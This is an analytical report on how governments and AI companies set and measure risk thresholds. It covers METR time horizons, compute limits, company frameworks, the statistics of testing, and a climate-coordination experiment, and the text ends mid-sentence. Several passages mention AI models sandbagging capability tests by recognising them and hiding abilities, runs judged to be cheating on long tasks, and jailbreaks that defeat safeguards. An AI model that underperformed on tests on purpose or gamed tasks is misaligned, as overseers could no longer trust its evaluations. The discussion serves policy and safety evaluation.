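METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

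P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works on them, and AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. Success also depends on more than a task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

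The growth rate depends on which models METR includes. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last column applies the trigger formula to each one.

| Models included | Doubling time | Trigger for 160 hours, with 12 months to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 44 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 23 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 9 hours |

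All three rates describe much the same data, but the highest trigger is almost five times the lowest. A cautious planner would use the most recent rate, although it is based on the fewest models.

METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update on publicly available models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that the best of these models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the trigger in the example is 16 hours. AI has already passed it, with a time horizon of about 40 hours, and would reach 160 hours after two more doublings, in about 7 months. A government that had assumed the old 7-month doubling time would have set its trigger at 49 hours, which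 AI has not yet reached.

Informed forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since changed its tasks, so the November figure is not strictly comparable with the forecast.

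### Where the measurements run out

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The times it records for humans are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than someone who knows the project. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

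The November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold for research judgement may therefore be further away than the time horizon suggests.

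The other limit is the supply of long tasks. The set that METR used from January had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set, and the trigger is 20 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but its full title still describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

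The uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. Cotra reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. If each doubling takes 4 months, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress, longer than the government's whole lead time. Officials with a 20-hour trigger could not have told from this result whether to act.

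Errors in the analysis matter less. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent time horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which is equivalent to little more than a month of progress. Cheating may be a bigger problem. METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

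The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost 5 months of growth at a 4-month doubling time. This error would largely cancel out if planners set their threshold using the same tests, since it would affect trigger and threshold alike, but not if they took "four working weeks" from a study of real jobs. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

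### Time lost before anyone knows

So far the government in the example has learned of every advance immediately. In practice a system can pass the trigger the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next test. A METR test takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't test every model, and it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public.

Developers can also use a model internally before they release it. Outsiders may learn little even when they are given access. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

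These delays belong in the lead time. If *m* is the gap between tests and *r* is the time from internal use to release, the trigger becomes

T = X × 2^(−(L + m + r)/d)

where L now covers only the decision and the response. Suppose both delays are 3 months. The total is then 18 months, and with a 4-month doubling time the trigger falls from 20 hours to 7. METR's estimates passed that level in February 2026, when it measured Claude Opus 4.6. A law that made developers report a model's test results as soon as they began using it internally would remove *r* and raise the trigger to 12 hours.

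Governments can gain more by responding faster. If officials drafted the law and hired staff in advance, cutting the response itself from 12 months to 6, the trigger with both delays included would be 20 hours again. They could then wait for better evidence before doing anything expensive.

### What breaks the rule

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same, but AI may shorten it by speeding up AI research. The speed-up at Anthropic that led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts suggests that this has begun. If the doubling time falls from 4 months to 2 when the indicator reaches the 20-hour trigger, the three doublings to 160 hours would take 6 months instead of 12. If the change is more gradual, with the first doubling taking 4 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before, the government would have 10.8 months.

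Frequent testing helps because officials can see the doubling times getting shorter and bring their plans forward. Adding a margin by setting the trigger at 15 hours instead of 20 would also restore the full 12 months in the gradual case. Protecting against a sudden halving of the doubling time would require a much lower trigger of 2.5 hours. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, was already above that, so the government would have had to start more than a year ago.

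Sudden jumps are harder to handle. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. A planner can allow for a jump of that size by dividing the trigger by 2.4. But if one release raised the time horizon from 15 hours to 160, it would pass the trigger and the threshold together. Monthly tests of released models would not help, because no intermediate model would exist to test. Developers might catch such a jump by testing a model during training.

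Some apparent jumps in AI time horizons may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A planner who took the doubling time from the 2-to-30-minute range would overestimate later growth and act too early.

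An indicator can also stop tracking the harm. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-based figures from an index of other benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve less weight than the finding that AI does much worse on real work. That finding agrees with METR's own results on messy tasks.

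Planners could correct for a constant gap by multiplying the threshold by the same factor, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A government relying on the METR scale would then act too early, and might be slower to act on the next warning. Failing to act is more dangerous. A model could become much better at helping someone make a pathogen while its time horizon for software barely moved, so the threshold would never be reached.

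More frequent tests wouldn't solve this problem, because they would give more precise measurements of the wrong thing. Adding a margin wouldn't solve it either, because nobody would know how large to make it. The Thames planners have this problem much less, because a flood happens when the water rises above the wall, and they can measure the height of both.

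## Which thresholds exist for advanced AI, and what do they measure?

Companies and lawmakers have set four kinds of thresholds for AI because no one can directly measure how dangerous a system is. A *risk threshold* limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. A *capability threshold* specifies something a system can do, and a *compute threshold* specifies a number of operations used to train it. A threshold on *observed effects* is crossed when something happens in the world, such as an attack. People care most about risk, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. Anyone with the training records can count operations, but the count is much less informative about harm.

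### Risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung gave the first full account of risk thresholds for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In one of their examples, an AI system must add no more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals will use it to cause a certain amount of economic damage. Such a rule makes explicit how much risk a company will accept. But Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to determine whether a particular model should be released. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on capability. They thought regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

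Aviation shows what a working risk threshold looks like. European and American regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They started from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity, and divided the allowance equally among them:

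10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Engineers check this by measuring how often each part fails and combining the rates, rather than by flying a new aircraft for a billion hours. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. American nuclear regulators use similar calculations for their goal of keeping a reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 each year.

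The calculation goes wrong if one cause can disable several parts at once, as the 2011 tsunami did to the backup generators at Fukushima. AI safeguards are especially prone to this. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, works on every copy of the model, and attackers search for jailbreaks. Developers also replace their models every few months, so no long safety record builds up. If *n* years pass without a catastrophe, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below 1% would therefore take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with similar models throughout.

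For now, companies and legislators mostly specify how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It applies to any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident, which could mean a probability of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

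### Calculating a cyber risk

Cybercrime offers more data than most AI risks because criminals attempt it every day. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts break a threat into variables they can measure, estimate the probabilities from tests of AI systems and data about attacks, and update them as evidence arrives. The paper's case study is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other valuable information.

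A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. A criminal gang is targeting a bank, and there is a 40% chance that it uses AI. An AI-written message gets past the bank's filters 50% of the time, and a human-written one 20% of the time. Any message that gets through has a 30% chance of obtaining a password. The gang's overall chance of success is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.096

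A cheap new model then raises the chance that the gang uses AI to 90%. The gang's chance of success rises from 9.6% to 14.1%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. A regulator that limits the increase to 5 points would allow the model. But if AI-written messages got past the filters 60% of the time instead of 50%, the increase would be 6 points and the regulator would block it. The bank could measure that rate by sending test messages through its own filters.

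Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its possible causes. If they learn that the gang succeeded before the new model came out, the probability that it used AI rises from 40% to 62.5%.

Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single threshold, so someone would still have to choose a limit, such as the 5 points in the example. Phishing is also an unusually easy case. For a biological attack, most of the inputs would be experts' guesses, and the network would combine them into a figure that looked more precise than it was. The network could still show which guess affected that figure most.

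### If-then commitments

Most companies base their decisions on capability, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Their policies usually contain *if-then commitments*, promises to take a specified measure if a system reaches a specified threshold. The main example in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get it to do so, and would delay releasing the model, or if necessary developing it, until the safeguards were ready.

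People who disagree about AI timelines can agree on such a promise, just as Dutch engineers with different climate projections could agree on the height at which a dike fails. A sceptic who thinks AI will never help anyone build a weapon expects the promise never to require any action.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, matched levels of capability to required safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

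Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a stricter version that needs a measurement on each side. The "if" is a level of some risk indicator, and the "then" is a level that the safeguards must reach. A company might promise, for example, that if more than 10% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with a model's help, skilled testers must need at least 100 hours to find a jailbreak. The company would also have to explain why safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk tolerable. (These figures are invented.)

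Capability tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model that answers examination questions about viruses may be little help to someone whose cells keep dying in the laboratory. Testers may also miss an ability that a determined attacker would find later, or a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

### Three companies on biological weapons

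Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that helps people make biological weapons. The table uses the lower threshold for any company that has two.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | People with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
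| What the AI helps them do | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and use them | Make known biological or chemical threats | Cause more expected harm, on a severe scale, in a set of reference scenarios |
| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | Enough to add that expected harm |

The Anthropic wording comes from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December. The OpenAI wording comes from its April 2025 framework. OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite in August because the framework, most of which dates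 from 2023, no longer suited its systems. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to assess its Astra model. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. A model that helped a novice grow a known pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's definition but probably not Anthropic's, which includes using the weapon. Google DeepMind's definition is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. To apply it, the company needs a rough estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which it cannot get by testing the model.

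None of the three states how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI's lower threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Whether researchers can test for the threshold depends on which it means. A trial with a dozen volunteers and a harmless substitute for the pathogen would reveal a model that enabled every novice, but if the model enabled only 0.01% of them, researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Yet 0.01% could matter a great deal for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

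The higher thresholds concern new weapons. OpenAI's covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold to follow the danger more closely. It now covers a model that a well-resourced team could use to design and deploy a new weapon, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The weapon must be able to cause a disaster at least as bad as Covid-19. This threshold is much more specific than most companies', but no one can run the full test, because the team would have to build the weapon.

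Both companies measure the help a model gives against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's lower threshold uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher one uses the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues quote, counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline moves as those improve. A moving baseline would let risk accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the last one did, and a company acts only when a single model doubles the likelihood. No model crosses the threshold, but after ten models the attacker is about 58 times as likely to succeed.

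### Who decides that a model has crossed?

Even a well-worded threshold needs a test and a score that counts as crossing it. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, though it admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

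Anthropic's early policy was more exact. It specified tests in advance and left a buffer of a sixfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so that a model would fail the tests well before it became dangerous. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

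If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts just under 10 months. A company that tested its models after every fourfold increase could discover the problem when only a factor of 1.5 remained, leaving about two months to respond. The need for a buffer remained after the figure of six was dropped, but outsiders no longer had a number to check.

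In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

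A company that combined the best practices among the 12 would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can copy governance from older industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. The low scores therefore probably reflect a lack of knowledge as well as companies' reluctance.

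These grades measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the graders, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that proposal. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

Other evidence confirms the lack of numbers, though. Jackson and colleagues list the cyber capability thresholds of seven companies. Only Magic, a small developer of coding models, gives figures for the effect on attackers. One of its conditions is that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another concerns a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing power. None of the seven thresholds includes a named test and a passing score. Elon Musk's xAI tied its thresholds for chemical, biological,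 radiological and nuclear risks to benchmarks but had not yet done so for cyber risks.

California's law may discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A court could check whether a model exceeded a stated score on a stated test much more easily than it could decide whether a company took "appropriate" measures, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise "appropriate" measures. Legislators could correct this by requiring each threshold to name the evidence that would show a model had crossed it.

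### Compute thresholds

Legal thresholds mostly use training compute, which can be measured without testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10²⁶ (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ in their definitions of a frontier model.

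Developers can estimate the number before they start training. For a standard language model,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below the American states'.

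Counting training operations is useful only if models that take more computing power to train are also more dangerous. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

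A fixed threshold therefore covers less of the danger each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, then after about two years a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶. The outsiders' errors also suggest that regulators can't rely on public estimates and need access to the developer's records.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they meant them only as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute to find models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations to decide what to do about them. Toh and Jain similarly argue that training compute should set a floor and not a ceiling, since it is a coarse measure whose link to capability changes as algorithms improve. A high count can justify more scrutiny, but a low one should not exempt a model that does well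 on dangerous tasks.

This reply answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it doesn't address the problem of a filter that misses models it should catch. If California counts operations the way Kaplan does, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall outside its definition of a frontier model, including some that were among the most capable in the world. The EU's lower threshold may have covered them, but nobody outside the company can tell because Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit.

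Both laws have ways to reduce this problem. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if it judges the model to be as capable as those above the threshold. California requires large companies to publish a safety framework if they have trained at least one model above 10²⁶, but its requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would still miss smaller models. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also create more paperwork for developers whose models pose little risk.

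Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A regulator might therefore learn more from a company's total computing use than from the number of operations used to train any one model.

### Observed effects

The remaining kind of threshold depends on what has already happened. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including cases where someone is hurt because a developer lost control of a model. Some company thresholds also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic has one for systems that organisations rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, and that are capable of serious sabotage. Its threshold for AI research applies if the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double.

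Real incidents can settle arguments that tests leave open. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. This made it hard to argue that AI would only help people who were already skilled. In the second, reported in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

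Officials can use such events as a threshold only if they notice them and establish that AI made a difference. If investigators recognise AI in one attack out of ten, a threshold of 100 reported attacks will not take effect until about 1,000 have happened. Anthropic could investigate these two cases because the attackers used its service. Toh and Jain point out that a developer can no longer monitor a model once it publishes the *weights*, the file of parameters that anyone can then run. If criminals switched to such models, reported incidents could fall while attacks rose.

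Waiting for harm to occur before acting makes most sense when the harm starts small. Officials can watch losses from AI-written phishing grow and still act before they become catastrophic. An engineered pandemic may give no warning, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. For biological weapons, developers therefore have to act on capability tests, which cannot safely include the final steps.

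## Can a threshold guide action before it has been measured?

Developers often have to choose safeguards for a model before anyone can measure how dangerous it is. A threshold can be unmeasured for several reasons, and what planning can still achieve depends on which one applies.

### What is missing?

Companies sometimes set a threshold that nobody can test for. In 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, the thresholds that have come out of such efforts are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. For example, nobody can fully test for Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons. Developers can still test whether a model helps with the easier steps that any weapons project must include. A model that can't help with those steps is very unlikely to help with the whole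 project, but one that can may or may not be dangerous. A company's plan can also set a date for producing a better test and name the person who decides until then.

In other cases a test exists, but nobody knows which score means harm. Jackson and colleagues describe one of Meta's thresholds as AI that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta links this to a measurable ability, solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. A puzzle has a known solution and nobody defending it, so a model could do well on puzzles and fail against a real company. Researchers could study the link by letting models with different scores attack a copy of a real network. Until they do, a developer should use a score to update its estimate of the danger, but not treat it as conclusive.

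The hardest case is a harm whose starting point nobody knows. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" at all. Staff might lose the ability to check what their systems are doing when AI does 30% of the research, or 90%, and measuring the percentage more accurately wouldn't show which. Planners can still agree on a line, as governments do with speed limits. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour gives drivers a rule to follow and the police a rule to enforce, even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed.

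### When to act without being sure

Suppose a safeguard costs F if the model turns out to be safe. If the model is dangerous, leaving the safeguard off costs M, which counts only the loss that the safeguard would have prevented, less its own cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The expected cost of a false alarm is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of a miss is p × M. Acting is better when the second is larger, which means when

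p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/20, or 5%. It doesn't need to believe that danger is likely.

In this hypothetical case, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test wrongly flags 30% of safe models. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous, if the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and if it catches only 60%.

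| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 80 |
| Safe models that pass | 560 | 560 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 3.4% | 12.5% |

A model that passes the better test is below the 5% line, so the developer can leave the safeguards off, but with the weaker test it is well above the line and the safeguards should stay on. The model and its result are the same in both columns, so doubt about the test can be enough to reverse the decision.

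The developer also needs to be fairly sure how good its test is. To break even, the test must catch about 85% of dangerous models. If the developer is 80% confident that its test catches 90% and otherwise thinks it catches only 60%, it should expect the test to catch 84%. A model that passes then has a 5.4% chance of being dangerous, which is still too high.

People who disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may not need to argue about the test. If a miss is less than 7 times as bad, passing even the weaker test is good enough. If it is more than 28 times as bad, passing even the better test is not enough. The quality of the test matters only between those figures. The starting estimate also matters, and it is a judgement that the formula can't supply. Someone who began with an 8% chance of danger instead of 20% would accept a pass on the weaker test.

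### Why passing a test proves little

Testers usually report how many times a model tried and failed to do something dangerous. Suppose it failed all 60 attempts. If its true success rate were *q*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is 4.9%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the model succeeds less than about once in 20 attempts. At a rate of 4.9%, an attacker who could try 100 times and recognise a success would have a better than 99% chance of getting one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

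Even that limit applies only to the tasks the testers tried and the model they tested. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking of chatbots. According to Sarma and colleagues, Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed substantially from the one Meta released. Meta had an interest in a high score there, but the same gap could arise in a safety test if a developer kept training the model after the testers finished.

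A model may also be able to do more than its testers get it to do. Sarma and colleagues report that developers often use unusual prompting techniques to get the scores they publish, and that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores. The lower score may be more realistic for a customer, but it is the wrong one to rely on for a safety test, because a determined attacker will also look for the prompts that work best.

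A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform on it. In the invented case, suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If a third of dangerous models recognise it, the test catches only 60% overall. The developer couldn't tell this from the results, because a model that hides an ability and a model that lacks it would both pass.

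Saturation causes a different kind of error. A test is *saturated* when nearly every new model scores near the top, so the scores no longer distinguish between models. MMLU, a widely used test of expert knowledge, dates from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many later models have clustered in the high 80s. ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles published in 2025 and designed to be harder for AI than an earlier set, was nearing saturation by February 2026, when Google's best model scored roughly 85% and Anthropic's 70%, according to Sarma and colleagues. A developer whose safety case depends on its model failing such a test will soon lose that case, whether or not the model is dangerous. High scores can also exaggerate ability. In one study, researchers removed answer options from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed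 the missing options 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training.

### Safeguards unless the danger can be ruled out

In the invented case, the developer's estimate before any test was 20%, four times the level at which it should act, so it should switch the safeguards on at the start and remove them only if a good test clears the model. This is a *precautionary default*. Anthropic applied one in May 2025 when it could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The default puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best access to the model and, if the safeguards are expensive, a good reason to pay for better tests.

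We can calculate the resulting loss for the same 1,000 models by counting safeguards on each safe model as 1 unit and each missed dangerous model as 19.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Follow the test that catches 60% | 240 | 80 | 1,760 |
| Safeguards on every model | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Follow the test that catches 90% | 240 | 20 | 620 |

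Trusting the weaker test costs more than twice as much as ignoring it and protecting everything. The better test improves on blanket safeguards, but only by 180 units out of 800.

As tests saturate, they clear fewer and fewer safe models, until the default applies to every model. This is a move from the last row of the table to the one above it, and it adds little cost as long as safeguards cost only 1 unit. Some safeguards cost far more. A filter that blocks some questions about viruses inconveniences a few biologists, while a company that halts training could lose its place in the market. Suppose a halt costs 10 units instead of 1 and prevents the same loss of 20. Going without the halt when the model is dangerous then costs 20 − 10 = 10 more than ordering it, and ordering it when the model is safe wastes 10. The developer should therefore order a halt only when the probability of danger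 exceeds 10/20, or 50%. At a 12.5% chance of danger, the developer should keep the filter on and continue training. A rule that orders a halt whenever nobody can rule out the danger would stop every developer whose tests had saturated, and most of them would look for a way out of it.

A default that always applies also no longer helps identify which models need attention. Mengesha warns that false positives damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. Developers can delay the point at which the default always applies by replacing tests before they saturate, though replacements take time to build and validate.

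### When several parties must hold back together

The rule so far covers only one decision-maker, but a careful developer achieves little if its rivals carry on. Economists have studied this problem in experiments about climate change, where countries must share the cost of staying below a dangerous level that nobody knows precisely.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten. The students did not know that the game was about the climate. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and up to ten more cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the pot ended up below a threshold, every member lost a sum, usually €15. Each student also had €20 that they could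 not spend on chips, so that nobody would leave in debt. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or a number between 100 and 200 that a computerised wheel picked, with equal probability, after everyone had bought their chips. The loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

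| Threshold | Loss | Average target proposed | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. All 20 groups that didn't know the threshold failed. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of reaching it, and the other four had a chance of at most 20%. The groups that didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the groups that did, but bought about half as much. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm.

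The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys 14 saves €1 and loses €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range raises the chance of safety by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also earns €0.05 from the chip, so they spend €1 to gain €0.20. Each student would therefore do best by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though the ten students together gain €2 from the same chip and would do best as a group by buying all 200.

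The calculation also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range of possible thresholds is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 0.05 + 15/w euros to its buyer, which covers its price only if

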